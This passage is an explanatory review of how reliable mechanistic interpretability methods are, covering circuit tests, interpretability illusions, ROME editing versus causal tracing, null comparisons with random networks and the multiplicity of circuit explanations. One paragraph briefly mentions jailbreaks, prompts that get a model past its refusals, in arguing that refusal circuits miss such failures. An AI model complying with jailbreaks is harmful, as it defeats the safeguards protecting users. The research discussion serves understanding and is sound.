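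Most circuit tests also score only one token, although many answers are longer. One task in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) is to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The answer is "2 * 5", but a first-token test checks only the "2". The researchers found circuits in Qwen3-8B using first tokens, then rescored them on complete answers in four tasks to see whether circuits from one task still worked on another.

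Scoring the complete answer instead of only its first token changed little for arithmetic written in words, and the pattern stayed broadly similar for converting expressions between numerals and words. In the task with "6 + 2 * 5", most circuits from language tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, did worse on the complete answer than on its first token. Kisako and colleagues call this check preliminary. They also give each score relative to the task's own circuit, so the comparison would not show a drop that affected all circuits equally.

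*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) had earlier described a version of this problem. Researchers often study a simplified version of a model's internal representations, for example one with fewer dimensions. The paper found that simplified versions that matched the original on familiar data differed from it on structures and nesting depths that had not occurred in training, with some doing worse than the original and others better. A simplified model that does better has the same fault as the IOI circuit, which gives the right name where the real model gives the wrong one.

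### Explaining only success

A defender of the IOI circuit could reply that nobody meant it to explain the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. Similarly, a good account of how people do mental arithmetic need not predict when they will make mistakes. On this view, the error agreement of 15.2% shows a limit to what the circuit explains but doesn't count against the explanation.

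This position is reasonable for research into how a model performs a task, as long as the researchers state the limit. It is much less useful for foreseeing failures. Before running the model on a new prompt, nobody knows whether it will succeed, so nobody knows whether an explanation of its successes applies. If people use the circuit to predict the answer anyway, it will predict the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the model gets it wrong, so they will miss most of the failures they were trying to find.

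The IOI results also make it hard to separate success from failure neatly. The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced pass through the same S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers that produce the right answers. The missing information about the object probably reaches those heads on successful prompts too, but too weakly to change the answer. If so, the account of success is also incomplete.

High error agreement would not be enough to show that a circuit explains a model's failures. Zhang and colleagues raised the error agreement of a Qwen-2.5 circuit from 38.5% to 62.8% by adding a fitted correction to the score of each answer option, but this correction does not show how the model makes its mistakes. They recommend error agreement as a necessary test and do not claim it is sufficient.

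*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about what interventions can support. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, researchers can conclude that the change has this effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism behind refusal or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Restricting a refusal circuit to cases where the model refuses would exclude every jailbreak that works, and those are failures a developer would want to foresee.

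## How have researchers been misled by convincing results?

A circuit that doesn't account for the model's errors is incomplete, but the model still uses its components. Researchers have also reported results that seemed to reveal a mechanism in the model but came from the method or the data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) called such a result an interpretability illusion in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In each of the four cases below, an extra test that took fairly little effort exposed the problem.

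### One neuron, three meanings

BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Researchers often try to find out what one of these numbers, or neurons, stands for by collecting the sentences that give it its highest values. If those sentences share a theme, researchers may wrongly conclude that the neuron detects that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone suggested a clear answer about what the neuron responds to, but the three answers were unrelated.

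To see how common this was, the researchers used four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the set contained top sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
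| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything. The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, but they look no more meaningful than random directions do.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the group of neighbours at the far end differs between datasets. The people looking for patterns contributed too. One of them recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded only 23 in 40.

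Some directions did have a stable meaning. Within a single dataset, a given word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as a given neuron's activation increased in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend went the same way in all four datasets in about 1.6% of cases, which is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets. But most of the trends found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

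Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly advise repeating the analysis on a second dataset, which would have caught the mistake but is not a complete safeguard. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict particular next words. The prompts that activated each neuron most came from at least two kinds of text, which the paper gives as one reason its results may avoid the illusion. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

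### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Nobody intervened on neuron 221, and a causal test might have prevented the error. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that interventions can also create illusions.

Models often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch a single direction within an activation and leave the rest alone. To patch from input A into input B along a direction *v* of length 1, they calculate

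patched activation = activation on B + (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) × *v*

where *p* is how far each activation extends along *v*. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best at locating concepts in *MIB*, finds *v* by training. It adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. When the patch works, the natural conclusion is that the intact model uses this direction to carry the feature.

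A small example shows how that conclusion can be wrong. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every real input, but the output is 4 times this number, so changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

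Input A has the feature, so its activation is (1, 0). Input B does not, so its activation is (−1, 0). The output is 0 for both. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, *v* = (0.71, 0.71):

- *p*(A) = 0.71 and *p*(B) = −0.71, so the difference is 1.41.
- 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1).
- The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output is 4.

| What is patched from A into B | Activation after the patch | Output |
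|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 4 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It takes the difference between the inputs in the first number and adds half of it to the second, producing an activation that no real input produces. A search for directions that change the output would choose this diagonal. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mix has the strongest effect, because the effect of a direction at angle α to the disconnected direction is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

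MLPs have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP expands the 768 numbers it receives into 3,072 hidden activations. It then compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output.

### The evidence from names and landmarks

For a real example, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to the Name Movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues still used distributed alignment search to look for the position signal in that MLP, and also in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch makes the model predict the repeated name, the wrong answer.

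| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

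A 100% fall in the logit difference would mean that the model no longer preferred either name on average. Patching along the direction in the MLP almost halves the difference, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increases it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so distributed alignment search can find real structure as well as illusions.

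Testing on new data did not expose the problem. The prompts in the table had names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not used in the search. Using more dimensions did not help either, since a search for 100 directions in the MLP produced a 62% fall and the same illusion.

In the most informative check, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights. They added the effect of each patch to the real MLP's output so that the model kept working. The direction they found reduced the logit difference more than the original one did. The search can therefore succeed without anything the MLP has learned, as long as the MLP receives the position signal and can write to components that respond to it.

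They found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when it recalled facts. Patching one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP also had a negligible effect.

Researchers would have caught these cases with two quick tests: patching the whole component, and patching only the part of the direction that later components can use. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update at a given position has to pass through it.

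### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs can make activations vary along directions that later components don't use, so it is normal for a direction to be partly disconnected from those components.

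Wu and colleagues argue that the test for disconnected parts would also reject good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies its input *x* to its output. Its hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third activation, direction (0, 0, 1), seems to carry the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this direction is disconnected, since raising the third activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the direction shrinks to (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the patched output is only 1.8. The direction fails the test because it keeps only 20% of its effect.

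This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. The patching formula calls for a direction of length 1, and if we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patched output is 5 and the direction passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues built to be illusory also passes. The network has a single output, so every direction that affects that output has the same connected part. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP with 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues also note that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal.

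Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. In the IOI experiment, the patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They say they routinely find much higher figures in their own work, such as about 85% in a study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. They distrust the fall in logit difference because it can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

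That objection is weaker for IOI, where the model is rarely so undecided. The average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.3. At that value, a 46.7% fall would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Counting changed answers also has a weakness. In their reply, Wu and colleagues searched for the position signal in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-Inhibition heads. If heads that matter can score 0% on their own, a score of 4.2% doesn't show that a component has no effect.

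Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way might only encode "give the other prompt's answer", and it would probably fail on any other fact. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for IOI.

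The two groups agree on more than their exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they changed 4% of answers through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream, close to the original figures. They concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names. On either group's account, it would be wrong to take the patch as proof that this MLP is part of the IOI mechanism.

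The two groups still disagree about what the direction is. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation to measure it against. They also describe an interpretation in which the direction is real: the network could have two pathways that cancel out, and the patch disturbs the balance by changing only one. In the two-number example, an activation of (−1, 0) has a component along each diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). One component contributes −2 to the output and the other contributes 2. Makelov and colleagues find this interpretation unlikely for real models, because the same near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this kind as interesting evidence about how the network is built.

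### Editing facts where they are not stored

The third case concerns where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to locate facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer recalled "Seattle", then restored clean activations in different parts of the model to see which helped bring the answer back. On average, restoring those of fairly early MLPs had the largest effect. The same group developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one such MLP. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

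Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. For each fact and layer they compared two scores:

tracing effect = (probability restored − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − before) ÷ (1 − before)

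In their illustration, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or 0.54. The rewrite score is 1 when the edited model is certain of the new, false answer.

If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

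ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to predict, and the layer's effect on success probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so the high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The scores also show that editing worked even though tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where the usual methods edit.

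Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on dormant pathways. A ROME edit adds a simple rule to the MLP's output weights. If *x* is the MLP's hidden activation, the edit adds

extra output = (*b* · *x*) × *a*

where *b* is chosen to respond to the subject and *a* pushes the model towards the new answer. The rule needs a hidden activation that distinguishes the Space Needle from other subjects, and an output that later layers will act on. An MLP can meet both conditions without storing anything about the Space Needle. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that ROME edits closely resembled an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

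A reasonable defence of causal tracing is that locating a fact and editing it answer different questions. Tracing measures where information about the right answer passes through the model, while editing measures where one can insert something strong enough to override it. All components add to the same residual stream, so an override could work from many places, including some that play no part in recall. Hase and colleagues accept much of this. They call tracing a reasonable method that has given insight into how models store facts, and conclude only that it doesn't tell us which layer to edit.

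They also tried to bring the two questions closer together. In one of four variants, the edit had to restore the right answer when the subject was noisy, as tracing does. Tracing results were then related to the edit's success, but always choosing a fairly early layer still worked better than using those results to choose one.

If editing and tracing answer different questions, as this defence holds, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing shows about where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues note that many studies had treated edits as such confirmation. To support a claim about location, researchers would at least have to make the same edit elsewhere in the model and show that it worked less well. Meng and colleagues did compare layers, but they averaged over facts, which hid the lack of any relationship between tracing results and editing success for individual facts.

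### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Several well-known methods for explaining what a network has learned return plausible explanations even for untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers. These networks have learned nothing, so the methods should not find anything to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects these cases. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, areas of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, 600 comparisons will produce about 30 false positives when there is no real effect.

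The paper repeats the experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. It compares the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive. Some of the correlations pass the usual 5% threshold, and a probe predicts the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. The correlations are easier to deal with than the probe's result, since a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

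A probe's success is harder to dismiss because it can reflect a real difference in the activations. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a review containing "terrible" will look different from one containing "wonderful". The probe can use that difference to classify sentiment with above-chance accuracy, although the network has never learned what either word means. That accuracy isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

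Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers often use automated interpretability to score the features that sparse autoencoders find. A language model describes each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) for the point that these scores can be high even for random structure. A good score therefore shows that the description fits the feature, but not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

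Interchange interventions can also mislead researchers, because of the flexible mappings mentioned earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the finding that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations of random networks.

Suppose the explanation is that a network checks whether a number is even. A random network may give every number a different activation, and an unrestricted mapping can simply label the activations for 2, 4 and 6 "even" and those for 1, 3 and 5 "odd". For an interchange intervention that changes "even" to "odd", the mapping can then select whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. The test can therefore succeed even though the mapping, rather than the network, sorts the numbers into even and odd. Restricting the mapping to simple directions removes much of this freedom, but it could also miss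 a real feature that the network stores in a more complicated form.

All these results would have looked different when compared with the same analysis of a random network. This check is older than the current methods. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the network's weights.

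### Why the results were convincing

Some of these interventions put the model into states that it never enters on its own. In the two-number example, the patch produced an activation of (0, 1), and the effect depended entirely on that activation. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. Before the patch, the MLP's output barely reflected the order of the names in the direction that the Name Movers respond to. After the patch, it reflected the reverse order strongly. An effect like this shows what the model would do in an artificial state. Researchers can check for it by comparing the patched activations and the resulting outputs with the range that occurs on ordinary inputs.

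Researchers have also been misled by searches with so much freedom that they were bound to find something. Distributed alignment search could choose any direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the training rewarded it for changing the output by any route. People looking for a theme in ten sentences have similar freedom, because they can decide what counts as a theme after reading them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the chance of a false discovery grows with the number of possible explanations, at least when the data can't single one out. Testing on new inputs helps only if the false explanation fails on them. The direction in the MLP worked on new names and templates because the dormant pathway was available on every IOI sentence.

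At first, all four cases lacked a null comparison, meaning the same analysis in a setting where the claimed mechanism is absent or irrelevant.

| Convincing result | Null comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People find a theme for 80% of BERT neurons | Random directions | 82% |
| One direction in an MLP reduces the logit difference by 46.7% | An MLP with random weights | A larger reduction |
| Edits at the usual layer have a rewrite score of 99% | Edits at other layers | Above 96% at all but the last layer tested |
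| Sparse autoencoder features have convincing descriptions | A transformer with random weights | The scores do not tell the two apart |

The choice of comparison matters as much as having one. Bolukbasi and colleagues would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had compared their neurons only with random sentences. Comparing GPT-J with a random network would not have settled the editing question either, because GPT-J does store the facts and the doubt was about where.

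*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models besides a fully random network. Randomizing only one block of layers shows whether a result depends on what that block has learned. Randomly rotating a representation shows whether particular neurons matter or any direction would give the same result. Researchers can also use a partly trained copy of the model to check whether the "mechanism" was there before the model could perform the task.

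A null comparison also allows a formal test. Researchers run the method on *N* randomized networks and count how many, *k*, score at least as well as the trained one. The usual formula for the probability of such a result by luck is

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (1 + *N*)

If none of 99 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 0.01, but if 20 do, *p* is 0.21 and the result is weak evidence, even if the score looked impressive by itself. The size of the gap matters too. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained model and 70% on random ones, when guessing would give 50%. Only 10 of the 30 points above chance can reflect anything the model learned. The paper reports that, for probes, this kind of test removes some false discoveries and substantially shrinks many of the remaining effects.

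The paper calls such corrections a low bar. Testing a method on a random network can show that it finds mechanisms everywhere, but an explanation that scores better than the random network may still be wrong about the trained model. When a model has redundant pathways, several incompatible explanations can fit it equally well, and all of them may score far above any random network.

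## Can contradictory explanations pass the same test?

Contradictory explanations can pass the same test, and a model with two routes to the same answer is enough to allow this. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same test equally well, and non-identifiable otherwise. Running the test on more prompts does not fix non-identifiability, because the rival explanations would pass equally well even with unlimited prompts.

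### The smallest case

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for the simplest version of the imaginary model with two mechanisms. The input, *X*, is 0 or 1. Components *A* and *B* both copy *X*, and the output is *A* OR *B*, so the output always equals *X*.

There are four candidate circuits: *A* alone, *B* alone, both, or neither. In a faithfulness test that sets everything outside the circuit to 0, the share of wrong outputs is as follows, where *p* is the probability that *X* is 1:

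error(*A*) = error(*B*) = error(*A* and *B*) = 0

error(neither) = *p*

Three circuits have perfect scores, even though one implies that *B* plays no part in the behaviour and another implies that *A* plays no part.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes. Here they would have to reject the pair, even though it is the only complete description of the model, and *A* and *B* would still tie. No other general preference can break the tie, because exchanging *A* and *B* gives exactly the same model, so any reason to prefer one applies equally to the other.

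Tests on single components show which of the contradictory circuits is correct. The researcher fixes one component at 0 or 1 and compares the model's output with what each circuit predicts. If a circuit leaves out a component, it predicts that changing that component will have no effect.

| Intervention | Model's output | *A* alone predicts | *B* alone predicts | *A* and *B* predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
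| None | *X* | *X* | *X* | *X* |
| Fix *A* at 1 | 1 | 1 | *X* | 1 |
| Fix *A* at 0 | *X* | 0 | *X* | *X* |
| Fix *B* at 1 | 1 | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Fix *B* at 0 | *X* | *X* | 0 | *X* |

With *A* fixed at 1, the model always outputs 1. Someone who thinks only *B* matters would still expect the output to equal *X*, and would be wrong whenever *X* is 0. If we run the five tests equally often and *X* is 1 half the time, each single-component circuit is wrong in 20% of cases and the circuit with both components is never wrong. The rows that fix a component at 0 amount to the completeness test from the original IOI study, and the rows that fix one at 1 are interchange interventions.

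As long as one candidate is exactly right, dropping tests can only lengthen the list of perfect explanations, so a developer can't remove the ambiguity by asking a narrower question. Adding tests can only shorten the list, but in this example we knew where to intervene. That is harder to know in a large network, where a second route may operate only on some inputs, or only after the first has failed, as the IOI backups do. The paper treats finding the right interventions for such networks as an open problem.

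### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

The two-path model is invented, so it doesn't show how often trained networks have this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

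Two explanations count as incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. XOR allows both kinds of conflict. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Alternatively, it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true. Both algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

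The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every sub-network that gave the right answer on all the validation data when run alone, then looked for ways to read each one's neurons as logic gates. Starting from the algorithm, they took two of the 56 formulas for XOR that the network had enough layers to compute, and looked for neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

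| What they counted | Number with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Readings of each circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average |
| Algorithms, out of the two tested | 2 |
| Placements of those algorithms in the network | 159 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. This total probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a search through every sub-network also finds pairs in which one circuit is the other plus a redundant component. But it also omits some explanations, because the search for interpretations ignored gates spread over several neurons. The algorithm-first result is more troubling for the causal tests, because two different algorithms both passed interchange interventions perfectly. In the two-path model, those interventions had distinguished between the competing explanations.

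Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. The number of explanations fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

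Nobody can repeat the full count on a language model. Méloux and colleagues tried a network larger than their toy ones, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

### The same circuit analysis, 15,840 ways

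In a real language model, researchers can at least repeat an analysis in every way a competent analyst might choose and see whether the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026) did this for GPT-2 small and the IOI task in *Explanation Multiplicity*, to find out whether a circuit could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

Each analysis combined seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement activations, the metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers the behaviour mostly depends on (early, middle or late) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale registered the plan and the decision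 rules before the main run.

One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a statement. If *n* of the *N* analyses give a particular statement, the share of pairs that disagree is

flip rate = 1 − (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all statements) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1))

The flip rate was 73.2%. There were nine different statements, and the rate would have been 88.9% if all were equally common. The most common was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%). The second most common was "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), which is nearly the opposite description of the same model doing the same task.

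No single choice was responsible. Fixing the metric, the most influential one, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement, and fixing any of the others left at least 70%. Circuit size mattered much more. It isn't one of the seven choices, because the analysis itself determines how many connections to keep, from 10 to 10,000. Mahale compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes:

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree | The same for random circuits |
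|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal sizes, the real circuits are more consistent than random ones, so they carry some information about the model. They look less consistent in the first row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and therefore always yields the same statement.

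Circuit size also explains much of the contradiction between the two most common statements. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed", since no other statement about a widely spread circuit occurred that often. These circuits account for 87% of that statement's occurrences. Another 2,492 circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. A circuit that small can hardly contain more than one step of the computation, and in IOI the heads that write the answer are in late layers. Statements about a very large circuit and a very small one can both be true of the part of the model each circuit covers.

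The problem remains among circuits of equal size. At every size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs produced different statements. The 27.5% in the table is lower only because it includes pairs of very large circuits, which never produced different statements.

### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale proposes that an authority should accept a statement only if nearly all defensible analyses lead to it. If π\* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement and α is the tolerated share of dissent, the rule is

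accept if π\* ≥ 1 − α

The tolerances in the study are 5%, 10% and 20%, so the required share is at least 80%. The measured share was 41.1%, and even the vaguest version of the statement, with only two possible values, reached 72.9%.

The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is best. The developer lists the options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports how many analyses agree. This also makes it harder for the developer to run many analyses and submit only the most reassuring result.

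Analyses can also agree on a false statement. Those that ablate one head at a time will all tend to overlook the same backups, so a statement that leaves the backups out could pass with a share of 100%. The share also depends on which analyses are in the pool. A developer could raise it by citing only similar methods, and a few poor but published methods could make a correct statement fail. In Mahale's pool, one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the surviving analyses instead of the planned 25%, because the others rejected most circuits. The 41.1% therefore describes this grid of analyses, not the probability that a competent analyst would reach that conclusion.

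The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication, with criteria for success, on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not yet run it when the paper came out on 12 August 2026.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. If they do, a high flip rate reflects how researchers summarise circuits more than it reflects the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this idea on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

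In the copying task, a prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words as a distraction, and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The researchers kept the task and the search method (ACDC) the same and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They ran three searches for each of four frequency ranges and three for a mixture, which gave 15 circuits per model.

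The circuits looked different. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same frequency range. But when the researchers tested a circuit on the prompts from another search in the same range, it was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own prompts.

They then looked at the connections that ACDC had selected for only one range. If these connections do something specific to that range, adding them to the connections common to all ranges should help mainly on that range. But they raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions performed about as well as the full circuits. These results suggest that the model has several workable routes for the same computation, and that small differences between prompts determine which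 of them the search keeps.

To check that the test could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other in these six models.

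Some of the evidence is weaker. In the largest model, circuits found on rare words were right on 92% of prompts with common words, but circuits found on common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rare words. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' connections. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, the gap was reversed in four of the five models. The study also swapped internal states between prompts from different frequency ranges, and the answer matched the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the swap replaced the whole residual stream at the final position in a late layer, which already contains the answer, so it would probably have worked whatever mechanism produced that answer.

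### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the IOI circuits got the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right about half the time will agree on half the prompts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that the statements differ because the mechanisms differ.

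A more likely reason for much of that result is that many of these circuits can't do the task. Circuits at the small end of the size range averaged 51% accuracy on a task the full model gets right 99% of the time. More than half of the analyses that produced a statement used a metric called comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, not what the circuit can do alone. That metric rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates, while the metric for sufficiency rejected 78%. Two circuits that can't do the task have no shared computation, so their kappa would be near zero whatever the model does.

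The search methods differ too. Mahale used methods from the attribution patching family, which score each connection separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried one of these, EAP-IG, as a check. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits were right on only 2% to 15% of prompts, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

But poor circuits can't fully explain the low agreement, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where average accuracy reached 95%. The Pythia study's circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual prompts in the four larger models, but this is close to what chance would produce. Circuits with accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts if their mistakes were unrelated. Circuits that transfer well could therefore still fail on different prompts, as the published IOI circuits do when compared with the full model.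 If so, they would be interchangeable as explanations of the model's successes, but not of its failures.

Several experiments would help to decide between the two accounts:

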